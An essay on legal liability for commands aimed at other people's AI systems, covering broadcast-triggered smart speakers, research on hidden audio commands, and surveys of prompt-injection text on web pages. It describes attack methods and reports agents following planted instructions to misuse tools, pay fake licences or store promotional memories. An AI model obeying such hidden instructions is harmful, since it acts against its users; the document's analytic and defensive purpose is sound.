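iF Design's *BMW Siri* (2015) describes a German radio spot for BMW that asked listeners to activate Siri on their own phones. The spot then dictated the launch date of a new car, and the phone added an appointment to the calendar. Listeners who took part may not have known exactly what the spot would dictate, but they had chosen to let it speak to their phones.

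Other commercials apparently woke devices unintentionally. In a 2014 commercial for Microsoft's Xbox, the actor Aaron Paul said "Xbox On", and many consoles with a voice sensor came on, according to the BBC. *Google Home's Super Bowl Ad Caused an Unexpected Activity* (Reisinger, 2017) reports that actors in a Google commercial during the February 2017 Super Bowl gave commands to a Google Home, and speakers in viewers' homes carried them out. According to a report preserved by the AI Incident Database, one speaker made whale noises, turned on the hallway lights and suggested a substitute for cardamom. Google said that it altered the sound of its commercials to make this less likely. It had therefore foreseen the problem and taken a precaution that didn't fully work, so its conduct was closer to carelessness than to malice or bad luck.

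Jim Patton, the San Diego presenter, was talking to people about a device, not imitating a command, and an audience would have understood him even with no such device in the room. When Snopes tried various requests on two Alexa devices, "order" was the only word that seemed to start a purchase. Patton's sentence contained "ordered", so in some homes it could plausibly have got as far as Alexa's request for confirmation.

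Comedy is harder to classify. *South Park* built jokes around both Alexa and Google's assistant in 2017, and talk-show hosts have built routines around Alexa. A writer may include a wake phrase because people now talk that way, or because the joke is that the viewer's own speaker will answer, and the words can be identical in both cases. If liability depended on whom the writer meant to address, telling these cases apart would require scripts, emails and marketing plans. Burger King's intention was clear because the company announced it to the press.

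### The cat food ruling

Only one advertising regulator's ruling on such a broadcast has attracted much attention. In February 2018, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled on a television commercial for Amazon's Echo Dot in which a man says "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food". A viewer complained that their own Echo Dot had then ordered cat food. The Drum's *Amazon TV ad dodges ASA ban* (2018) reports that this was the only complaint, and that the ASA had never before ruled on a television advertisement that accidentally activated a voice assistant.

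The ASA applied a general rule that broadcasters' advertisements must show "a sense of responsibility to the audience and to society". Amazon replied that it marked its commercials so that customers' devices would not respond to them. If the marking failed, it said, the customer still had to confirm the purchase, and Amazon would automatically cancel any unconfirmed order. Amazon acknowledged that the viewer's device had created an order for cat food that day, which the viewer had canceled at once. Clearcast, the body that checks British television commercials before they air, had approved this one after Amazon described the same safeguards.

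The ASA agreed that the commercial had caused the device to start an order, but rejected the complaint because it understood from Amazon that no purchase could go through without the account owner's knowledge.

The decision was reasonable, but the ASA considered only whether the viewer could end up paying for unwanted cat food. It did not treat activating somebody's speaker as a wrong in itself. It also relied on safeguards that Amazon had because it was both the advertiser and the agent maker. Amazon could mark the commercial for its own devices and cancel the order in its own shop, while a pet-food company using the same line could have done neither.

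Lawyers at Lewis Silkin, a British firm that advises advertisers, warned clients against taking the ruling as permission. They expected the ASA to uphold a complaint if an advertiser used the technique deliberately, repeatedly or on a large scale, and thought that consumer protection authorities might also step in. They are probably right, but the ASA's reasoning doesn't establish this. Taken literally, it would also make Burger King's commercial acceptable, because that commercial could not have led to a purchase. To rule against Burger King, the ASA would have to decide that deliberately triggering people's devices is irresponsible even when it costs them nothing. The rule's wording is broad enough to allow that.

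### How a speaker ignores a broadcast

Device makers dealt with the problem mainly through engineering. Amazon uses an acoustic fingerprint, a compact summary of a recording that lets software recognize the recording even when it plays from a television across a noisy room. According to a 2019 VentureBeat article, the software divides the sound into short, overlapping slices of time and measures the energy in different frequency bands in each slice, which produces a grid of numbers. For each two-by-two block of the grid, it records a single bit that depends on whether the energy is rising or falling across the block. These bits form the fingerprint. If a new sound produces nearly the same bits, the software treats it as the same recording.

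Most Echo devices store a small set of fingerprints of commercials that Amazon knows about. A device that finds a match never wakes up. Because the speaker's processor is weak, the set generally covers only advertisements that Amazon expects to be on the air at the time. Amazon's servers hold a larger collection, and if the match happens there, the speaker wakes briefly and then turns itself off.

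Amazon has no stored fingerprint for a surprise mention on a talk show, so its servers compare the audio of each request with a sample of others that arrive at about the same time. If the audio matches requests from at least two other customers, the system flags a possible broadcast and examines it more closely. It also keeps the new fingerprint for a while to recognize later replays. Fortune (2018) reported that, according to Amazon, this stops as many as 80 to 90% of devices from responding.

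Even at the success rates Amazon gives, a surprise broadcast that reached a million homes with an Echo would trigger between 100,000 and 200,000 devices. Some of these failures are unavoidable, since the servers can't detect a pattern until several devices have sent them the sound.

The method also recognizes only recordings, so it can't stop a stranger who shouts through a window, and it offers little protection against a new recording that plays in one home. Advertising that reaches households at different times, or in different versions, gives the servers fewer simultaneous matches. Even cooperative advertisers can defeat the method by accident. Amazon's *Review Process* tells marketers that they can't edit a commercial after Amazon has fingerprinted it, and that even shortening the clip prevents a match. Burger King exploited a similar weakness in Google's block by changing the voice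 in its advertisement.

Commercials that play through the Echo itself are another gap. Amazon's *Audio Fingerprinting*, a guide for advertisers, recommends leaving the wake word out of them because there is no reliable way to stop the device from waking itself.

According to Quartz, an Amazon patent described a different approach, in which the commercial carries an inaudible signal instructing Alexa to ignore the wake word. The signal would protect owners only if advertisers chose to include it, and an advertiser who wanted the speaker to respond would leave it out. Amazon's researchers have also trained software to distinguish a television from a live person, partly by measuring when the sound reaches each of the speaker's microphones. Using 311 hours of recordings, they improved recognition of broadcast sound by 8 to 37%, depending on the type of audio. This method could in principle catch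 a recording nobody has heard before, but the improvement fell far short of complete protection.

### Rules for advertisers

In AdExchanger's *Could Burger King’s Stunt Lead To Stricter Protocol Around Voice Activated Ads?*, marketing executive Scott Linzer said there were no guidelines on using voice assistants in this way when the Whopper commercial aired. He wanted the platforms to write guidelines and penalize advertisers who ignored them.

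Amazon's *How to Interact with Alexa* now requires marketers to submit any audio containing one of its wake words for fingerprinting, at least 12 business days before the first broadcast if the audio is for television. The commercial can't open with the wake word, because the software needs about three seconds of other sound on either side of it. If the script includes a shopping request, no character may go on to confirm the purchase. Without this rule, a character could say "yes" at the right moment and complete the confirmation step on which the ASA based its decision in the cat food case.

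Amazon also tells marketers to show only a device's owner, or the owner's close family, speaking to it. Ads may not show a friend or a housekeeper doing so, because Amazon's terms let only the owner use the device. In practice, Echo speakers answer a much wider range of people, but the rule shows that Amazon believes the owner has the right to decide who may speak to a device.

These conditions apply to companies that work with Amazon or use its brand. Amazon's *Alexa Auto Marketing and Brand Guidelines*, for example, requires companies to comply if they want to keep using the Alexa logo. A burger chain that only says "Alexa" in a television commercial doesn't use the logo, so losing the right to it would have no effect. Public advertising codes could fill this gap, but neither Britain nor the United States seems to have adopted a specific rule on wake phrases. Lewis Silkin expected Clearcast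 to start checking for obvious triggers, which would stop some British commercials before they aired.

Advertisers already have a lawful way to get a response by voice. Amazon sells audio advertisements that invite the listener to say "Alexa, add to cart". Because the listener gives the command, nobody has to guess whether the owner would have agreed. An advertiser can therefore hardly argue that it needs to speak to the device directly.

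### Consent and its substitutes

The wake phrase is also a privacy control. In *Watching Burger King’s Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*, Price (2017), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that Burger King took over that control and used it to make the devices record people in their homes. On this view, the wrong is complete once the speaker starts listening, regardless of how it responds.

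People who let a guest ask their speaker about the weather haven't invited every advertiser to use it, even if they keep it in the same room as a television and it answers anyone. Some critics blamed Google for designing it to answer anyone. In April 2017, owners had no way to make a Google Home respond only to familiar voices. They could mute the speaker or the television, or put up with the advertisement. It is hard to infer consent from their failure to refuse when the product offered no practical way to refuse advertisers alone.

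Burger King's openness counts in its favor, since viewers knew whom to blame and Google was able to identify and block the recording the same day. However, the question reached viewers and their speakers at the same moment, so viewers had no chance to refuse. The campaign was also not completely open, because the commercial did not mention that someone, apparently at Burger King, had rewritten the encyclopedia entry. Viewers therefore heard advertising copy in the voice they were used to hearing for neutral information.

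A better excuse is that the result was trivial. One sentence about a hamburger is less of an imposition than many ordinary commercials. But the advertiser doesn't know what else is going on in the room, and Price worried that the speakers might have picked up private conversations. Burger King also could not guarantee that the result would stay trivial, since the speakers read out whatever the Wikipedia page said at the time. A prankster had written that the Whopper contained cyanide, and a child who heard this would not have known it was a prank.

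An owner's ability to undo the result should affect the size of a penalty more than whether one is imposed. The viewer in the British case canceled the cat food at once and lost perhaps a minute. The drivers in the Toyota case had more difficulty because the command disabled the tool they would have used to reverse it. Neither the viewer nor the drivers had asked for this extra work, and an advertiser that doesn't ask permission shouldn't get credit because its audience can undo the result.

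A sensible rule would therefore forbid advertisers from deliberately addressing other people's devices without an invitation, even if this causes no purchase or damage. Burger King would have violated it with the first commercial, and its decision to get around Google's block would justify a larger penalty for the later ones. BMW and Patton would have complied. Google's Super Bowl commercial would not fall under a ban on deliberate triggering, but a regulator could still require advertisers that know about the risk to take reasonable precautions.

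Advertising regulators are better placed than courts to police commercials that trigger people's devices. Few people would sue over a speaker that talked about hamburgers for ten seconds, and the damages would be close to nothing. The annoyance matters because one commercial can cause it in thousands of homes at once, and a regulator can consider the combined effect.

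## Voice commands that people cannot hear or understand

Viewers of Burger King's ad could hear the words that activated their speakers, but since 2016 researchers have made recordings that command a voice assistant while people in the room hear hiss, ordinary music or nothing at all. Concealing the command keeps the owner from objecting and is also evidence of the intent of the recording's author. The strength of that evidence depends on whether such sounds ever arise by accident.

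### How a machine finds words in noise

Speech recognition software discards most of the sound it receives. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical system, which first removes frequencies outside the range of the human voice. It then cuts the recording into slices of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each slice to a short list of numbers that mostly represent its dominant frequencies. Finally, it matches the numbers to speech sounds and uses clues such as grammar to choose the most likely words.

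Speech recognition software converts sound into numbers, and very different sounds can produce nearly the same numbers. People also listen for qualities that the numbers don't capture, such as the smoothness of a voice. An attacker can therefore distort a recorded command until a person hears only noise, while the software still recognizes the words.

Some attacks use ultrasound to exploit the microphone. People can't hear frequencies above about 20 kilohertz, but a microphone picks some of them up, and its circuits distort them slightly. An attacker can design an ultrasonic signal so that this distortion recreates a spoken command inside the device. The software then receives what looks like ordinary speech.

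Music can also carry a command. Newer speech recognition software uses neural networks, which can react strongly to changes that people barely notice. An attacker can calculate changes to a song that make the network recognize a command in it. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

### Noise that phones obeyed

Carlini and colleagues first assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the software's inner workings and can only submit sounds and see which words come back. They distorted three commands and played them in a conference room, about three meters from a Samsung phone and an iPhone running Google's assistant, with recordings of places such as a casino and a shopping mall as background noise. Online workers tried to write down what they heard. The workers could replay each sound and earned a bonus for every correct answer, so people in a living room would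 probably have understood less.

| Command | Phones, clear version | Phones, distorted version | Listeners, clear version | Listeners, distorted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The phones failed to recognize speech from more than 3.5 meters away. Listeners understood the distorted emergency-call command slightly better than the clear version. The researchers had thought the distorted version was unintelligible, but they were poor judges because they already knew what it said.

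Carlini and colleagues then gave the attacker complete knowledge of an open-source recognition program, CMU Sphinx. A computer took 32 hours to produce one hidden command, which told a phone to take a picture. Played from half a meter away in a quiet room, it worked 82 times out of 100. Only one of listeners' 377 attempts to transcribe commands of this kind captured the meaning. When the researchers put such a sound between two spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, and the others apparently didn't recognize it as speech.

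The team also tested defenses. A beep that announces each command would be hard for an attacker to mask, but owners may learn to ignore it. Spoken puzzles meant to prove that a person is present worked poorly, because Google's speech recognition solved more than half of them. A detector trained on distorted commands caught 99.8% of them and wrongly rejected 0.2% of genuine ones, but it caught 69% of the commands made with full knowledge of Sphinx, which were not in its training data.

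Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, made the noise method much faster. They could distort a command in seconds without knowing how the target system worked. When they submitted sound files directly, they fooled all twelve systems they tested, seven of them commercial. They also played four phrases through a loudspeaker one foot from a microphone. Google's and Microsoft's speech services recognized all four, and Wit.ai recognized two. Like ordinary commands, the distorted ones work less well in noisy rooms.

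Two of the twelve systems identify speakers by voice. Both accepted distorted recordings of the right person, so a device set to respond only to its owner may also respond to a stranger who has a recording of the owner. The researchers tested this only with sound files.

Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test. They argued that an online survey can't control for listeners' age, hearing or equipment, and relied instead on published research about human hearing. The lack of a test is a real gap, because Carlini and colleagues badly misjudged how well people would understand the emergency-call command they had created.

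### Ultrasound at close range

In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang and colleagues used ultrasound to give voice assistants commands that nobody could hear. A 2023 survey, *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, lists Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google's assistant among the systems that responded. *DolphinAttack* reports that the parts the researchers added to a smartphone to transmit the commands cost less than $3.

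These attacks worked only at short range. Another survey, *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), puts the longest distance at about 175 centimeters. Song and Mittal's *POSTER: Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports reaching an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from two to three meters. Roy, Shen and colleagues' *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2018) explains that earlier attacks worked only within five feet of an Echo, and that attempts to extend the range made them audible.

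Ultrasound also needs a special transmitter near the target. Ordinary audio equipment reproduces very little sound above the range of human hearing, so a podcast or television commercial is unlikely to deliver an ultrasonic command. The person responsible would more often be someone who was nearby or had planted a device than a broadcaster.

Device makers can do a lot to protect against inaudible commands. They can design microphones that suppress ultrasound, but the *DolphinAttack* researchers at Zhejiang University pointed out that a new design doesn't help people who already own a vulnerable phone. They considered software detection more practical. A later detector, which relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound, caught 99% of inaudible commands.

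### Commands inside songs

A song can travel much further than an ultrasonic signal. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in rock, rap, pop and soft music. They targeted Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition program whose workings they knew. Kaldi recognized every command when they submitted the songs as files. They then played songs aloud in a meeting room, 1.5 meters from an iPhone that recorded the sound for Kaldi. Success rates ranged from 60 to 96%, depending on the loudspeaker and the command.

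One of those commands told an Echo to make a credit card payment, so this is the closest experiment to the podcast with the inaudible order. But Kaldi only turns speech into text, and the researchers did not test whether a real Echo would have made the payment.

None of the 204 people in the listening survey identified a command. But on average, 65% found the songs prepared for loudspeakers abnormal, and 40% blamed the loudspeaker or thought they heard something like radio noise. Only about 2% thought the noise came from the song itself.

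Yuan and colleagues also put a five-second clip in a YouTube video and transmitted it on an FM radio frequency. In both tests, a popular Chinese voice-typing app recognized the words "open the door". The YouTube version worked from up to half a meter away. The app never recognized a different command to turn on airplane mode. DeepSpeech, another speech recognition program, found no commands in the songs the researchers tested.

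In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked household products including Google Home and the Amazon Echo. They had no access to the companies' software, but learned enough to make the attacks from about 1,500 queries to a company's public speech service. They chose a set of commands that included opening a door, and for 98% of these they produced at least one song that triggered the command.

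That figure makes the attack look more reliable than it was. A song counted as working if it triggered the device twice in up to 30 attempts. About three-quarters of the commands worked more than a third of the time. One song controlled an Echo from two meters away, while another worked on Microsoft's Cortana from no more than 50 centimeters. On first hearing, no listener could make out more than half the words of a command, although 16% thought someone was talking in the background.

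Several of the songs worked on Siri in January 2019 but had stopped working by July, probably because Apple had changed its software. A different volume or brand of loudspeaker could also make the attack fail.

### Recordings given to AI agents

The assistants in these experiments turned speech into text and then looked for a command. Many current voice models process the sound itself, and people give them recordings, such as a meeting to transcribe or a piece of music to identify. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker who controls only the recording can hijack the model without knowing what its user will ask.

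The researchers tested 13 models and disguised the changes to each recording as natural room echo. The attacks caused six kinds of misbehavior, with average success rates from 79 to 96% on user requests that had not been used to prepare the recordings. The misbehavior ranged in severity from refusing to help to misusing tools, for example by downloading a file or emailing the user's calendar to a stranger. One model, SpeechGPT, resisted most of the attacks.

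A small model from the French company Mistral completed the calendar attack only 59% of the time because it often prompted the user to confirm before sending the email.

The researchers then tried the recordings on three commercial agents from Mistral and Microsoft. The agents misused their tools 41% to 65% of the time. An attacker using untested recordings would probably get lower rates, since the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on their own copies of related models.

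The biggest change since 2020 is how the sound reaches the agent. A recording no longer needs a wake phrase, and distance and room noise don't matter if the user uploads the file. Some agents also fetch audio from web pages and messages by themselves. A recording can therefore hijack an agent much as a web page can, without anyone playing it aloud.

In other respects, the new evidence is weaker than the old. Chen, Wang and colleagues delivered every recording as a file, so they did not show that a podcast playing in a kitchen can hijack a current agent. They also used no human listeners and judged how well the commands were disguised by measuring how much the audio had changed. Their method requires the internal details of the target model or a closely related one, although many companies publish these.

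Defenses remain patchy. A written warning to the model about hidden instructions barely helped in most tests. A model asked to check its own answers detected only 28% of the attacks. A detector that compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request caught 93%, but only 69% when the attacker adapted to it. Running such a detector requires access to the model's inner workings, which usually only the agent maker has.

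### What concealment says about intent

Ordinary speech can contain a wake phrase for innocent reasons, as Jim Patton's remark did. A complete command that people hear as music is much harder to explain innocently. In every one of these experiments, the researchers chose a command and then disguised it with special software or equipment. Even then, many recordings failed on a system slightly different from the one they were made for. Ordinary music will therefore hardly ever contain a working command by chance, let alone one that orders a particular product from its seller.

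Recordings can wake a voice assistant by accident. Chen, Yuan and colleagues played the older *CommanderSong* recordings to devices that the recordings were not designed for. Some occasionally woke Google's assistant, which recognized part of the sound as "Hey Google", but none made a device carry out the hidden command. A court should therefore treat a song that places an order as strong evidence of a deliberate attack, but give very little weight to the fact that a song woke a speaker.

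The most plausible innocent explanation for a hidden command is that a noisy recording picked up a real one in the background. Someone at a party might ask a smart speaker to order more ice while a podcaster is recording nearby, and a listener's device might later detect words that the listener misses. An expert could probably distinguish this from a manufactured command by examining the audio, and the podcaster would not usually profit from the order.

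Concealment proves that someone wanted to address a machine without people noticing, but not that they wanted to do harm. Amazon, for example, has patented an inaudible signal that keeps Echo speakers from responding to a commercial, which protects listeners. A court also has to look at what the instruction makes the device do and who benefits before it can infer a harmful purpose. Whether hiding the instruction is a form of deception is a separate legal question.

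Researchers also hide commands on purpose, but they can usually show why. Chen, Wang and colleagues ran their own models in isolation, used placeholder addresses instead of real ones, and reported the weaknesses to Mistral and Microsoft. An attacker who claims to be a researcher after getting caught will have trouble producing similar records. The YouTube and radio tests by Yuan and colleagues are harder to defend, because a public channel can reach strangers' phones and good motives would not undo any harm.

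Several teams have also put their hidden commands online as demonstrations. If a news program played one, it could trigger viewers' devices, much as the old recording on Bobby Bones's show triggered alert equipment. The presenter would know that the sound contained a command, but would not want it to work. Playing it might be careless, but that is a different wrong from building a command to steal from people.

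Hiding a command is therefore evidence of intent against whoever made the sound and anyone who knowingly put it where strangers' devices would act on it, but not against a podcaster who unknowingly buys background music with a command in it. The same inference should apply when listeners understand a command that someone tried to hide, as they did with the emergency call, because the attempt shows the same intent.

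### What listeners and carriers can notice

People often notice that such a recording sounds odd but don't realize that it contains a command. A listener who blames the sound on a cheap loudspeaker has no reason to object, so silence can't count as consent. The device may still reveal the attack with a light or a spoken request for confirmation, though the household in the podcast case would get no such request. An agent that processes recordings while its user is asleep may give no sign at all.

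The victim will also find it hard to prove what happened. A household that discovers an unexpected order may suspect a child or a guest before a podcast. The best evidence could be the audio that the speaker sent to its maker's servers, so the victim may need that company's help to make a case against anyone.

An attacker can't expect laboratory success rates in people's homes, but one broadcast can reach many devices, so even a very unreliable attack could be worthwhile. At the lowest rate that Chen, Yuan and colleagues counted as a success, two in 30, a song played once near 100,000 suitable devices would trigger about 6,700 of them. Amazon's method of comparing simultaneous requests might stop much of an attack made through a live broadcast, but it would be less useful against one made through a podcast.

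A carrier can't find these commands by having staff listen. The reviewers who approved the *Olympus Has Fallen* trailer could hear the alert tones in it, but a reviewer checking one of these songs would hear a slightly poor recording. Software does better. Yuan and colleagues cut the success rate of their loudspeaker attack to 8% by lowering the audio's sampling rate. But a carrier doesn't know which assistant an attacker is targeting, and each assistant's software changes. These limits affect how much screening the law can reasonably demand from broadcasters and platforms.

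Researchers carried out the attacks in these experiments as demonstrations. It is unclear whether anyone has used hidden audio against the public, and a lack of complaints would prove little, since a victim might see only an unexplained purchase. Lawmakers have firmer evidence about hidden text, which researchers have found on real web pages.

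## Instructions to AI agents on web pages, and what they are for

In the most detailed count of instructions to AI systems on real websites, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 such instructions. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Thousands came from site owners who wanted AI visitors to leave, identify themselves or produce nonsense. This mix matters for the law because someone trying to steal secrets may hide text in the same way as a site owner who objects to AI visitors.

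### Counting the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues relied mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 snapshot, which covered 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They collected typical phrases from earlier research and reports of attacks, such as commands for a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and expanded the list to 3,963 by swapping in synonyms. They also searched Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected machines and so find servers that no web page links to.

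The search produced 31,206 matches, about half of them false alarms such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped matches that shared the same wording and position on the page, then judged whether the text instructed a machine or only discussed such instructions. However, they counted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page, as genuine without a closer look. Headers account for 7,887 instructions, over half the total. The shortcut is fair because hardly anyone would put a tutorial in a header.

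Instructions to AI agents are still rare on the open web, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. In the Common Crawl data, about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 contained an instruction. The 10,000 most popular sites had lower rates than the rest. The instructions tend to stay in place once added. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained one.

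Much of the text is copied. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the instructions, and one template appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 affected hosts. A shared tool or a single operator may be responsible for all 1,018, so the number of hosts is a poor measure of how many people chose to add instructions.

### Who writes them and who can see them

Adding the Censys and Shodan results barely changes the breakdown: site operators placed 78.4% of the instructions, outside contributors 20.1% and commenters 1.4%. The commenters' share is probably too low for the internet as a whole, because Common Crawl lacks most social media and anything behind a login, where strangers post much of their writing.

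Comments can also reach an AI system without an agent visiting the page. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) studied 17 plugins that small businesses use to add a chatbot to their websites. Fifteen of them can collect text from the site for the chatbot to use in its answers, and they don't separate the owner's product descriptions from customers' reviews. In a random sample of online shops, about 13% had already exposed their chatbots to other people's text in this way. A review containing malicious instructions could therefore make a shop's chatbot act against the shop's customers.

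Around 87% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to people. The true share may be higher, because when the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, many instructions in the body of a page had disappeared or the page no longer worked. They could see only 236 instructions, and more than 98% of the instructions whose visibility they could determine were invisible.

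Invisible text isn't always meant to deceive, however. About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, mainly headers, code comments and data meant for search engines. Web pages have always carried text for machines in these places, so an owner who addresses a machine in a header is following normal practice. Another 18% or so were in the part of the page that browsers do display, but the author had hidden them by making the text tiny, matching its color to the background or covering it with something else. A command inside a song has almost no innocent explanation, and disguised text on a web page deserves that suspicion much more than text in a header does.

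The security company Palo Alto Networks reports a very different figure from its own monitoring, in which 37.8% of the methods for delivering instructions used plainly visible text. It doesn't say how many pages this percentage is based on or how it selected them, so the two results are hard to reconcile. A rule against hidden instructions might therefore miss very few cases or more than a third of them.

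### How often models obey

To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly picked 100 different ones, each with the page it came from. They asked 13 models to summarize every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials (1.6%).

| Format of the page | Share of trials in which models obeyed |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% |
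| HTML code | 1.1% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% |
| Complete server response, including headers | 0.2% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows where a sentence was hidden. Small models obeyed in 8% of the plain-text trials. The result for complete server responses looks better than it is, since about a quarter of those trials failed outright, mostly because the input was too long for the model.

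The commercial models flagged the planted instruction as suspicious in about a quarter of their trials, but in six cases across the study a model identified the planted text and followed it anyway. In a smaller test, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* found that one assistant obeyed and three warned the user.

These rates are for models that summarize a page, and none of the 13 could spend money or send email. An agent with such tools might do better or worse, depending on its safeguards. An instruction that fails 98 times out of 100 can still benefit its author if it stays online for a year and thousands of agents read it.

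### What a keyword search misses

A search for known phrases finds only instructions that use them. It misses instructions in most other languages, in images, or in scrambled text that a model can decode. It also misses pages that show an instruction to AI agents and a clean version to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their count as a minimum.

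The search method also affected the sample. Of the instructions found, 99% tried to replace the model's task outright, but the researchers had searched largely for phrases that do exactly that. A page that describes a small fee as a normal part of the job might contain none of the 3,963 phrases. OpenAI has found that the most effective attacks resemble this kind of social engineering, so the search probably caught many of the clumsiest instructions and missed some of the most dangerous. The low rate of obedience and the tiny number of thefts may therefore understate the danger.

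Google's scan, published on April 23, 2026, has a similar weakness. Google found that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but published no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. To find the instructions, Google searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages for common phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results.

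### Sorting the purposes

Khodayari and colleagues gave each instruction one or more labels for its purpose.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 | 10 |

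The study classes disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have carried both kinds of instruction, probably often in the same text. An owner who objects to scraping might forbid the use of a page and, in the same notice, tell the machine to output random numbers. Many of the 8,894 disruptions are therefore likely to be rather spiteful acts of self-defense.

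For liability it makes more sense to sort the instructions by what their authors were after: theft, self-promotion, mischief, research or self-defense.

#### Theft

Theft is rare in both scans. Google found a few unsophisticated attempts to steal data, and its published example came from a site owner running an experiment.

The two campaigns that Mascellino reported in July 2026 were more serious. According to Zscaler, which discovered them, one used a website posing as software documentation, with hidden text to convince AI agents that a $3 license would fix an error. The site offered a worthless key in return for payment by card or cryptocurrency, and it showed human programmers the same payment options. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, ran it in isolation with 26 different models, and found that it made the payment with four of them.

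The other campaign used a fake site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems that the site was official. Two of the 26 models treated the site as official in at least one test, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

Four out of 26 is about 15%, roughly ten times the rate at which models obeyed in the summarization trials. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap is plausible because buying a license could help a programmer's agent fix an error, while outputting random numbers does nothing to help an agent write a summary.

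It isn't clear that anyone lost money. The cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. Counting reports may also overstate the number of thieves, because Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks both list the same fake running blog, which tried to make agents buy shoes.

#### Self-promotion

Of the 1,521 instructions about reputation, 1,040 promoted a product or some content, 542 demanded that AI systems cite the page as a source, and 502 demanded positive reviews (some did more than one). Google saw some elaborate examples that appeared to come from automated marketing software.

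Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to influence AI assistants beyond a single conversation. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The visitor expects a summary, but the request also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stores this may favor the company weeks later, in a conversation about something else. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies in links that people had received by email. All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor. Microsoft didn't measure how often these requests worked, and says the results varied between assistants and over time.

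These links are an awkward case because the instruction arrives as the user's own message. Labeling text as coming from the user or from outside offers no protection, since the instruction would be labeled as the user's. The visitor chose to click and could have read the whole request by inspecting the link. But a person who clicks a button for a summary has not agreed to a lasting change in the assistant's memory.

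Job applicants also hide instructions to AI systems in their resumes. Search Engine Journal cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 resumes that found hidden instructions in about 1% of them, or nearly 2,000 documents. On the web, Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 instructions promoting job candidates. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found that researchers had hidden text in draft papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, and one known example told AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. People seem far more willing to hide instructions when they expect an AI system to judge them personally and have a lot to gain from a good verdict.

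Subtler promotion may work better than any of this. In their October 2026 experiments, Wang and colleagues found that sellers' instructions worked best when the agent tied the product to the user's needs. Simulated users rejected every replayed proposal that didn't fit their requirements. In longer conversations, where the simulated user could object, full approval rose from two of 25 tasks to six. Wang and colleagues did not look for such instructions on real websites, and a search for crude override phrases could easily miss them. Whether such self-promotion is unlawful depends largely on the law of deception.

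#### Mischief and research

Some people put instructions on web pages just to see what agents will do. They ask for a poem, a change of tone or a story about a unicorn. These pranks may waste a little of the user's time, but someone with the same motive can also write a destructive instruction. Khodayari and colleagues counted 157 instructions containing computer commands, some of which would delete files or databases. Google found similar ones and thought them unlikely to succeed. Someone who publishes such a command as a joke is still relying on every agent that visits the page to ignore it.

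Pages written for research are the hardest to count. The scans excluded pages that only discuss injection, but a live experiment looks the same as an attack to any agent that reads it. Saxton's fake council page could have misled a resident about the price of a bin collection if the resident's agent had found it. A clear notice on the page would help show that it was an experiment.

### The case for defensive instructions

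Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list which automated visitors may fetch which pages, but nothing forces a visitor to comply. Search Engine World reports that in an earlier test nine of twelve AI crawlers ignored the file. Owners can also block particular bots by name or network address. The web development blog Go Make Things calls using both methods untenable in the long term, because bots change their names and addresses and new ones keep appearing.

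An instruction in the page doesn't need this upkeep. Eric Bailey, who blogs about web accessibility, wanted to stop companies from training AI on his writing without his consent. He proposed ending each post with a hidden instruction for language models to print one word an enormous number of times, hoping to make scraping expensive. The website Go Make Things adopted the idea, with an instruction to produce a sea shanty instead.

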